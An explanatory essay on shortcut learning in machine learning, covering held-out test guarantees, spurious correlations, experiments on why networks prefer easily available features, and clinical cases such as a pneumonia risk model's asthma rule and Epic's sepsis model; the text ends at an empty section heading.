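# Shortcut Learning and the Need to Understand Training Data

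## What a test score tells a designer, and what it does not

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model gets its answers right by using a pattern its designers never meant it to use. The pattern holds in the data they collected, so the model passes their tests, but it fails when it is used where the pattern does not hold. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) grouped scattered failures of this kind under one name. They included image classifiers that recognised cows by the grass they stood on, and an Amazon hiring tool that had learned from past decisions to prefer men. Since these models had looked successful, it helps to know exactly what a test score measures.

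A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. Its designers do not write the sorting rule themselves. They collect examples, label each one with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match most of the labels. This produces a rule that fits most of the labels, but nothing in the procedure specifies which rule the designers wanted. As Steinmann, Divo and colleagues point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a model being trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds receives pictures and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

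A high score on the training examples proves little, because a program that stored them in a table would get every one right and have no answer for new ones. Designers therefore shuffle the collection, train on most of it and measure accuracy on the rest, which is called the held-out test. An external test uses data from another place or time, or from other people. It costs more, and most benchmarks (the shared tests researchers use to compare models) use only held-out data.

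Developers usually train large models in two stages. In pretraining, they use a large general collection of data, such as millions of photographs or text from the web. In fine-tuning, the same developer or another one continues the training on a much smaller set of examples for a specific task. This reduces the amount of labelled data needed, but it also means that the team doing the fine-tuning may know its own examples well and the pretraining data hardly at all.

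Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is rare. If 5% of patients have a disease, a program that calls everybody healthy is 95% accurate. Medical studies often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead. This is the chance that a model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The program that calls everybody healthy also gets 0.5, because it gives every patient the same score.

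### The guarantee behind a held-out test

Suppose that a designer has a finished model and n test examples, each an independent draw from the same distribution as the cases the model will meet in use. On each example the model is either right or wrong, so estimating its true accuracy is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses. An inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance of a misleading sample: the measured accuracy differs from the true one by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Set that probability equal to δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true accuracy lies within

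√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the measured one. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 this comes to 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in its chapter *Generalization in Classification*, uses the one-sided form, which guards against error in one direction only, and arrives at roughly 15,000 examples for a margin of one point.

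The formula depends only on n and δ. It is the same whether the pictures show birds or tumours, whoever took them, and however the model works inside, so a designer can use the guarantee without understanding the data. Much of machine learning has developed around this freedom. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the custom as "Anything goes on the training set." The textbook chapter *Datasets* observes that researchers with a record score in Chinese-to-English translation may point out, almost as a credential, that none of them speaks Chinese.

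The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that the designer settles on the model before looking at the test. If the designer tests twenty candidates, all fixed in advance, the margin on 10,000 examples widens only to about 1.8 points. But if the designer reads the score, changes the model and tests again, the design now depends on the test, and the formula no longer applies. In practice this has done less damage than it might have. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two widely used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by the original procedures. According to *Datasets*, the models that did better on the old tests also tended to do better on the new ones. Yet every model lost accuracy, by about as much as the field had gained in five years, because the new images came from a slightly different distribution.

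The more fragile condition is that the test examples come from the same distribution as the cases in use. A held-out test cannot check this, because splitting a collection at random makes the test set resemble the training set, whether or not either resembles the cases in use.

### Background and shape

A designer might test two models on 10,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 95% of the photographs, the background matches the animal, with grass behind a cow and sand behind a camel. The background model uses only the background and scores 95%. The shape model uses the animal's outline and scores 92%, here and everywhere else, because some of the animals are half hidden. The margins of error around the two scores do not overlap, so the designer can be confident that the background model is better for photographs like these, and picks it.

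The designer then tests both models in a region where farmers keep both animals on both kinds of ground, so the background matches the animal half the time. The model that relies on background falls to 50% accuracy, no better than chance, while the one that relies on shape stays at 92%.

The test result was correct, and a more capable model that used both cues would have had the same problem. If the two cues err independently, the most accurate rule for the collected photographs is to follow the background whenever the cues disagree, because the odds that the background is right are 19 to 1, against 11.5 to 1 for the other cue. That rule gives the same answers as a model that reads only the background. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call it a structural failure when the rule the designers want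 cannot also be the one that scores best on the data they have.

In the usual terms, shape is the core feature in this example, the one the designers meant the model to use. The link between background and animal is a spurious correlation, because it holds in the dataset but not in the intended use. The difference between the collection and the region is a distribution shift. "Grass means cow" is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data and the held-out test but fails when conditions change.

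How badly a model fails depends on the shift. The background reader's accuracy equals the rate of agreement, so it remains the better model until agreement drops below 92%, and it does worse than chance only below 50%. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a simple mathematical model, in which a correlation in the training data need not lead to a learned shortcut, and a learned shortcut leads to failure only when the correlation in use falls below a threshold. A suspicious pattern in a dataset is therefore a reason to test the model, but it is not yet evidence that the model will fail.

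Where the correlation vanishes altogether, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives the cost of relying on it as an identity. Write h for the model's output, y for the label, and h̄ for the output averaged over the spurious feature while the core feature stays fixed. If the spurious feature adds nothing about the label once the core feature is known, then, averaging over the cases in use,

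E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The last term is the variation that the spurious feature alone causes. It is never negative, so averaging the feature out cannot raise this error. For the background reader in the mixed region, with the labels coded 0 and 1, h̄ is one half for every photograph. Each term on the right is then one quarter, and they add up to the error rate of one half. If the background still agreed with the animal 70% of the time, it would carry some real information about the animal, and the argument would not cover that information.

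### Where shortcuts come from

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by narrowing down the rules that a model could follow. Only some rules fit the training data, and some of those fail the held-out test, which is ordinary overfitting. Among the rules that pass, shortcuts are the ones that fail under changed conditions, and what is left is the intended solution. In their demonstration, the training pictures always showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would pass a held-out test. A simple neural network did well on new pictures of the same sort, but dropped to random guessing once location no longer indicated the answer. It used location rather than shape because of how training works, and nothing in the data showed that the researchers cared about shape.

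Whether a feature is spurious thus depends on the purpose. Steinmann and colleagues note that if the designers wanted to sort photographs by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird the distraction. They trace spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people collect the data, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

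The link often comes from a confounder, which is something that influences both the input and the label and so connects them without either causing the other. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Each hospital had its own rate of pneumonia, so the token helped to predict the disease even though it had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. The confounder here is the hospital, but many machine-learning papers use the word for features like the token, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against.

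Leakage occurs when the training data contains information the model will not have when it makes predictions. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The model was supposed to help doctors make that judgement, so in use there would be no ink. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. Their definition also covers test examples that overlap with the training set. When they corrected the errors in studies that predict civil wars, complex models lost their apparent advantage over logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

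### Many models with the same score

In the cow and camel example, the wrong model scored higher on the test. If the background had matched the animal in 92% of the photographs, both models would have scored 92%, and the test would have given no basis for choosing between them. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on the held-out test. These models may still behave very differently in use.

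Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.45 with four infectious days. The two forecasts match in the first weeks, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in one and about 12% in the other.

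The same thing happens in neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting values. Their accuracy on the held-out test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the clean photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. Underspecification accounts for the differences between the copies, but it does not explain the much larger drop in accuracy that all fifty shared, which averaged 56 points.

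The same researchers also fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point. AUROC varied more between models on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, which would add noise by itself, but the difference was still unlikely to be due to chance in a statistical test that accounted for the sizes (p = 0.007). A hospital with the new camera could not have told from the standard scores which of the ten models to install.

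The remedy depends on the failure, though in both cases someone has to know what to look for. When the data favour the shortcut, training with another random seed will probably produce the same shortcut, so the designers have to change the data or the training objective. When several models tie on held-out accuracy, the designers can pick a better one by testing for the behaviour they need.

### A horse that could count

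Machine-learning researchers also call shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that answered sums by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst knew that circus trainers steer horses with small gestures, so he tested Hans with the questioner out of sight. Hans got only 2 of 35 answers right, compared with 50 of 56 when he could see the questioner. He had been responding to a slight change in posture that people make, without noticing, as the taps reach the correct number. More trials under the usual conditions would only have confirmed the good score.

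The designers of a model face the same difficulty, with far more data than anyone can inspect. One view is that they can rely on the model without understanding what it learned from, as long as they test it under the conditions in which it will be used. This view has roots in Breiman's *Statistical Modeling*, which defended methods that treat the process behind the data as unknown. The other view is that designers need to understand the data to know which conditions to test.

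## Why training prefers the easier feature: experiments with two features

In the example of cows and camels, the background became the shortcut because it matched the label more often than the animal's outline did. But networks also learn shortcuts that predict the label less well than the intended feature does, so a designer can't find every shortcut by counting how often each feature agrees with the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain this with two properties of a feature: predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label in the training data, and availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. The two are hard to separate in real photographs, so the researchers made artificial data in which they could vary each independently.

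### A dataset with two adjustable features

Each example begins with a label y, either −1 or +1, and two numbers, z_c for the core feature and z_s for the possible shortcut. The researchers drew both numbers from bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ_c·y and μ_s·y, so positive examples tend to have positive values. A feature's predictivity is how often its sign matches the label, and it rises with μ. They set the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 (a μ of about 1.28) and varied the shortcut's between 0.5 and 0.9. Within each class, the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6.

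The network does not receive these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the feature's amplification. A large α corresponds to a feature that fills much of the input or varies over a wide range. It adds no information, since a program that knew the two directions could recover z_s and z_c exactly, whatever the factors were. The researchers also varied availability by nesting: they passed a feature through several layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the input, so that a model has to undo those layers to read it.

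Some use of the shortcut is justified here because it carries information about the label. With a shortcut of predictivity 0.85, the best rule gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut and is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone. Hermann and colleagues found the best rule for each dataset with linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that is optimal for data of this form. They then tested the trained network and the optimal rule on the same 900 probes, a grid covering combinations of the two features, and scored how much each relied on the shortcut. The score is +1 if the decisions follow the shortcut alone and −1 if they follow the core feature alone. Shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal rule's score, so it is zero when the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the optimal rule does.

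### What increased the bias

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives. In a nonlinear network, the layer then transforms those sums, for instance by replacing every negative sum with zero, which is called ReLU. Hermann and colleagues trained an eight-layer ReLU network on 3,200 examples and averaged the results of ten runs. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut's predictivity was 0.85, amplifying it 64 times as much as the other feature was enough to produce a bias towards it.

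Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Purely linear networks stayed close to the optimal rule, but a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) with a ReLU nonlinearity was enough to cause a bias. As expected, nesting also affected the bias, and networks relied more on a feature near the surface than on one that several layers had scrambled.

In images, a factor much smaller than 64 was enough to make a network prefer the shortcut. The researchers drew a circle and a square at random positions in each picture, and coloured each shape according to the value of its feature. The circle's colour was the shortcut. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on the circle the more pixels it covered. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards it even when the circle was less predictive. A background usually covers more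 of a photograph than the object does, which may be why networks so often use backgrounds.

The researchers found a similar result with real photographs, though they could only infer availability there. They trained ResNet-18 to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity's face as attractive, and varied how often a smile agreed with that label. As the agreement rose, accuracy on faces where the two disagreed fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Photographs of birds on land and water backgrounds showed the same pattern, and the networks made fewer errors on mismatched birds and backgrounds when the bird was larger or the background was grey.

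### Why linear networks escape, and when they do not

Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Training a very wide network is approximately the same as kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The formula for similarity, called the kernel, depends on the network's design. For a linear network it is the dot product. The researchers asked how much the predictions would change if one of the two features were rescaled slightly. In a linear network the effect is the same for both features, however much more amplified one of them is. In a ReLU network the predictions are more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ. If the features are equally predictive, that is always the more available one. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the values of μ are about 1.04 and 1.28, so the predictions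 are more sensitive to the shortcut once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times that of the core feature.

This result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The two sensitivities agree in their first eight derivatives and differ only in the ninth. The proof also relies on several simplifications: a two-layer network of unlimited width, a simpler curve in place of the exact ReLU kernel, and classes so tightly clustered that their spread hardly matters.

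The last of these assumptions matters. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied linear networks on data with a realistic spread, using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes a very wide network. They treated a dataset as a set of clusters, large ones where the shortcut agrees with the label and small ones where it does not. A kernel has basic patterns, called eigenfunctions, and training fits the label along each at a different speed. The error along a pattern shrinks as exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. Patterns that belong to large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

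A head start would not matter much if the other patterns caught up. Lim and colleagues show that they do not. When the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the size of the weight that the trained network gives to a cluster's direction is

w = π·m / (v + π·m²),

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters. If v is zero, π cancels out and the size of the cluster makes no difference. If v and m are both 1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. This does not contradict the earlier theorem. The formula describes the best linear rule for such data, so a measure that subtracts the optimal rule would record little or no bias. A linear network escapes the pull of availability, but it still learns a shortcut that the proportions of the data favour.

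### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Researchers already knew that training tends to find simple rules, and had mostly welcomed this as the reason large networks do well on new examples. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined the drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie on one side of a point and all negative examples on the other. The boundary needs four pieces if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

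In one dataset, every example had one coordinate of the simple kind and 49 with five bands, and each coordinate predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple coordinate between examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others left their predictions unchanged. In a further experiment, the simple coordinate allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the others, now with seven bands, still allowed 100%. The networks ignored the better features and scored about 95%, although networks of the same sizes reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple coordinate. The bias therefore lowered accuracy even on held-out data with no distribution shift, and a designer who saw only the 95% score could not have known that the data allowed a higher one.

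Shah and colleagues then stacked pictures, always placing a handwritten 0 above a car and a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on that task alone. The researchers called the bias extreme, which may be too strong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same pictures and finds, by isolating the leading components of a spectral analysis, that networks do learn the vehicle features. A network can apparently contain information that has no visible effect on its answers.

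Gradient starvation explains how an easy feature keeps a network from learning others during training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) worked out the theory for cross-entropy, the most common loss (the measure of error that training reduces) in classification. Let f be the network's output, whose sign gives the predicted class, and let y be the correct label, +1 or -1. Each example changes the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(y·f)). At the start, f is near zero and this factor is about 0.5. Once an easy feature raises y·f to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The example then hardly changes the weights, even if it contains other useful features.

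In their formal definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, again in a very wide network. They illustrate it with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so nothing in training pushes it to learn chess.

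Pezeshki and colleagues propose penalising large outputs, so that examples keep contributing to training after the network has learned the easy feature. They tested this on coloured digits, where the task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Because a quarter of the labels were wrong, shape could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90% of the training examples but in only 10% of the test examples. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test, and the penalty raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network that saw the digits in grey. However, they tuned the penalty on the test data, where the colour correlation was reversed, so the result depended on knowing which correlation would break. Lim and colleagues add that in a linear network a very strong penalty leads to the same decision boundary as training with squared error, and that boundary still favours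 the shortcut.

In all these accounts, whether a network learns a feature depends on what else is in the data. Networks learned the many-banded coordinates easily enough when no simpler one competed with them. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports the same for images whose label depends on texture. Networks relied on a few coarse patterns even though the fine detail was more predictive, and they used the fine detail when the coarse patterns were absent.

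Researchers disagree about what makes a feature easy to learn. Hermann and colleagues object that the "strength" of a feature in the theory of gradient starvation mixes predictivity with availability. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists other possible measures of ease, such as how few parameters a model needs to learn the feature, or how well a simple readout can find it in an untrained network. Paren expects these measures to be correlated in most practical cases, but Paren's experiments suggest that the data alone can't determine how easy a feature is. The features were parities, in which the label depends on whether a hidden half of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, coped better with noisy labels than plain layered networks did, but had more trouble with long parities, even when these predicted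 the label perfectly. The two types also differed in size and training settings, so their design may not explain the whole difference.

### How many examples it takes

In some cases, more data can move a model from the shortcut to the intended solution. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, who argue that aligning AI systems requires an understanding of how data shapes them, take a formula for this from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. Bayesian inference gives each possible solution a probability in light of the data. For n examples, the negative logarithm of that probability is, up to a constant and smaller terms,

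n·loss + λ·log n,

so the solution with the lowest total is the most probable. The loss is the average error per example. The coefficient λ measures complexity, and it is lower for solutions that still work when the weights change slightly in many directions.

Suppose the intended solution's loss is lower by 0.001, while the simpler solution's λ is lower by 50. With 10,000 examples, the simpler solution's extra errors add 10 to its total, but its lower λ subtracts 50·log(10,000), or about 460. With a million examples, the errors add 1,000 and the lower λ subtracts only about 690, so the intended solution is more probable. The two amounts are equal when n/log n is 50/0.001, or 50,000, which happens at about 670,000 examples. Below that number, the less accurate solution is more probable, even though unlimited data would favor the intended one.

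The formula describes Bayesian inference, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that gradient descent behaves similarly, with more training steps corresponding to more examples. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers first approached a simpler solution and later settled on a more complex one with lower loss. In this case, the simpler solution generalised, while the later one was memorisation.

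Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested a closely related rule on ordinary networks. Their rule gives each solution a fixed penalty for its complexity plus a penalty per example for its errors, and the network should learn the solution with the lowest total. They again used coloured digits, with colour as the simple feature and shape as the more predictive one. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many. Across all their settings, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

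The same rule implies that more data can do harm. Marty and colleagues also added watermarks that predicted the label more reliably than shape did, but a network had to memorise many separate patterns to use them. With a moderate number of examples the networks used shape, and with more they switched to the watermarks. Collecting more data therefore helps only if the intended solution is the most accurate one for the data. It was not the most accurate one for the cow and camel photographs, so adding more photographs of the same kind would only have further favoured the background.

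### What a designer would have to measure

To foresee a shortcut, a designer would need to know how predictive each feature is, how available it is to the model, and how many examples there are to offset the difference. Measuring predictivity only requires labelling the background of each photograph as grass or sand and counting how often each background appears with each animal.

Availability is harder to measure. Marty and colleagues estimate how hard a feature is to learn. They shuffle every other feature, train networks on increasingly large samples, and add up the extra error on unseen examples until learning levels off. This works if the designer can shuffle the features separately, which is easy with coloured digits and difficult with X-rays. A simpler indication is the share of variation in the raw data that a feature accounts for. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary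 Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that networks first learn the features with the greatest variance. In its version of the coloured digits, colour accounted for 25.4% of the total variance.

Lim and colleagues measure availability on real photographs by checking how closely a feature's labels line up with the leading eigenfunctions of the network's kernel. Availability depends on the network's earlier training as well as on the dataset. They trained ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A network that started from random weights relied on colour. One pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, relied more on the animals themselves, and the true label was more available to it than colour. Anyone fine-tuning a model would therefore have to measure availability on that model itself.

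All of these measurements also require the designer to name the feature beforehand. The researchers had put the features into the artificial datasets themselves, and Lim and colleagues identified the shortcut in the real photographs by looking at the trained network's mistakes. The measurement can miss even a named shortcut when the data contains another one. In a variant of their bird photographs with smaller birds, 78% of the training pictures showed landbirds, and the network began by calling every bird a landbird. These early predictions matched the true labels more often than the backgrounds, so the true labels appeared more available and the background looked harmless. On the test, however, the trained network's predictions followed the background more closely than the birds.

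## Pneumonia and sepsis scores that learned from doctors' decisions

The features in hospital records, unlike those in photographs, have names, such as age, asthma and heart rate, so a designer can list them and measure how well each one predicts the outcome. But these measurements also reflect the decisions of doctors, who saw the same information first and acted on it. Their decisions change what happens to the patient and leave traces in the record, such as an order for a blood test, so a model trained on the record can learn what doctors did as well as how the disease progresses. This happened with pneumonia models in the 1990s, whose designers noticed in time, and with a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals installed.

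### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the pneumonia project, which Caruana had worked on. The project aimed to predict each patient's probability of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each feature. On another dataset the gap was about 0.02.

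The researchers were also trying a less accurate method that learned rules people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, yet the rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

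A held-out test could not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set. If hospitals had used the model, it would have caused a distribution shift, because asthmatic patients would have received low risk scores and gone home without the care that had made their risk low.

Unlike the metal token on an X-ray, asthma affected the outcome, through the treatment it prompted. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they go to intensive care and that 20% would die at home. An insurer forecasting next year's deaths needs the 5% figure, because hospitals will go on treating these patients as they do now. The asthma rule is a sound predictor for that purpose, and the insurer has no reason to remove it. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs the 20% figure, which the data do not contain because hospitals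 sent hardly any of these patients home. The rule is therefore a shortcut when used for the doctor's decision.

The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern too, since a much simpler method had. They could have retrained a network without the asthmatic patients, removed asthma from the inputs, or relabeled the asthmatic patients as if they had died, although relabeling would have confused receiving care with dying. They decided against using the networks because the data might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could then learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home.

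They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the weight and change it from negative to positive. However, its AUROC on the first dataset was 0.09 lower than the networks', and a less accurate model misjudges patients too. It is hard to say how much of that 0.09 would have helped patients. Any pattern that held under existing care improved a model's test score, so some of the networks' lead may have come from patterns like the asthma rule.

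### Curves that doctors can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a method that did not require such a sacrifice. An additive model replaces the straight lines of logistic regression with curves. Their version also allows for pairs of features:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ sets the average risk. Each f_j is a curve that turns one feature, such as age, into an amount added to or subtracted from the score. Each f_ij does the same for two features together, and a doctor can view it as a coloured map. The training procedure builds the one-feature curves out of many small decision trees, then adds the feature pairs that best account for the remaining errors. The model contains nothing else, so the curves and maps together show exactly how it reaches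 its predictions.

In this dataset, 10.86% of the patients died, which corresponds to a starting score of about −2.1. The age curve adds about 0.35 for patients aged 85 and over and subtracts about 0.25 for those under 50. If the other terms add nothing, the predicted risk is 14.7% for the older group and 8.7% for the younger group.

Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its 56 terms covered each of the 46 features and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many decision trees. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the additive model came close to them. The differences are small, but at least on this dataset, a model could be readable without performing worse.

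Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. A doctor can delete the asthma curve, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because training centres every curve on zero, deleting one does not shift the predictions overall. The curves also showed two patterns that the earlier project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected the same cause as for asthma, since these patients may also get care earlier and get more of it.

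Other curves showed how staff had filled in the records, which the designers could not have learned from an AUROC of 0.858. Patients with a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a substance that can indicate kidney damage, had a reduced risk. Zero meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal, and doctors probably don't order the test for patients who look healthy. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

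Deleting the asthma curve doesn't fully correct the model, because it treats asthma as neutral, while the doctors believed it was dangerous. To raise the curve by the right amount, they would need an estimate of asthma's risk from outside the data. Other features among the 46, such as wheezing, may also carry part of the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves can change when someone adds or removes a correlated feature and retrains the model.

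Experts also have to read the curves. The researchers' second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. Experts cannot examine that many carefully, so the researchers suggest sorting the terms by importance. Sorting helps experts find patterns that affect many patients, but a pattern that endangers a small group could be near the bottom of the list. The asthma curve stood out only because it contradicted medical knowledge, and a curve that matches what doctors expect is much easier to overlook.

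### A sepsis model that used antibiotic orders

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that causes the organs to begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. Many American hospitals keep their medical records in software made by Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen, the software alerts the staff.

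Epic developed this first version on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations. It was a logistic regression, the kind of model the pneumonia researchers had preferred because people can read it. Its predictors included antibiotics, which doctors order when they suspect an infection. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic took its sepsis labels from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model was therefore learning to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, partly from antibiotic orders, which were a sign that they already had.

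This is a form of leakage, because the doctor has not yet ordered anything when a warning would be useful. It's hard to catch by reading the weights. Doctors would question a negative weight on asthma, but they would expect a positive weight on antibiotics, since patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic points out that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and all the inputs. They could have read the formula without seeing a problem, unless they asked when each input enters the record.

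Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of them. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model produced alerts for 18% of the hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time (7% of all sepsis cases).

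In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's reply that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the necessary tuning, and that their low threshold would suit a rapid response team better than ordinary ward staff. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUROC, which takes every possible threshold into account, and Michigan Medicine used a threshold of 6, within the range that Epic recommended. The 183 patients count in the model's favour, but for each of them staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 hospitalisations. Singh said the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

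### Before and after the first order

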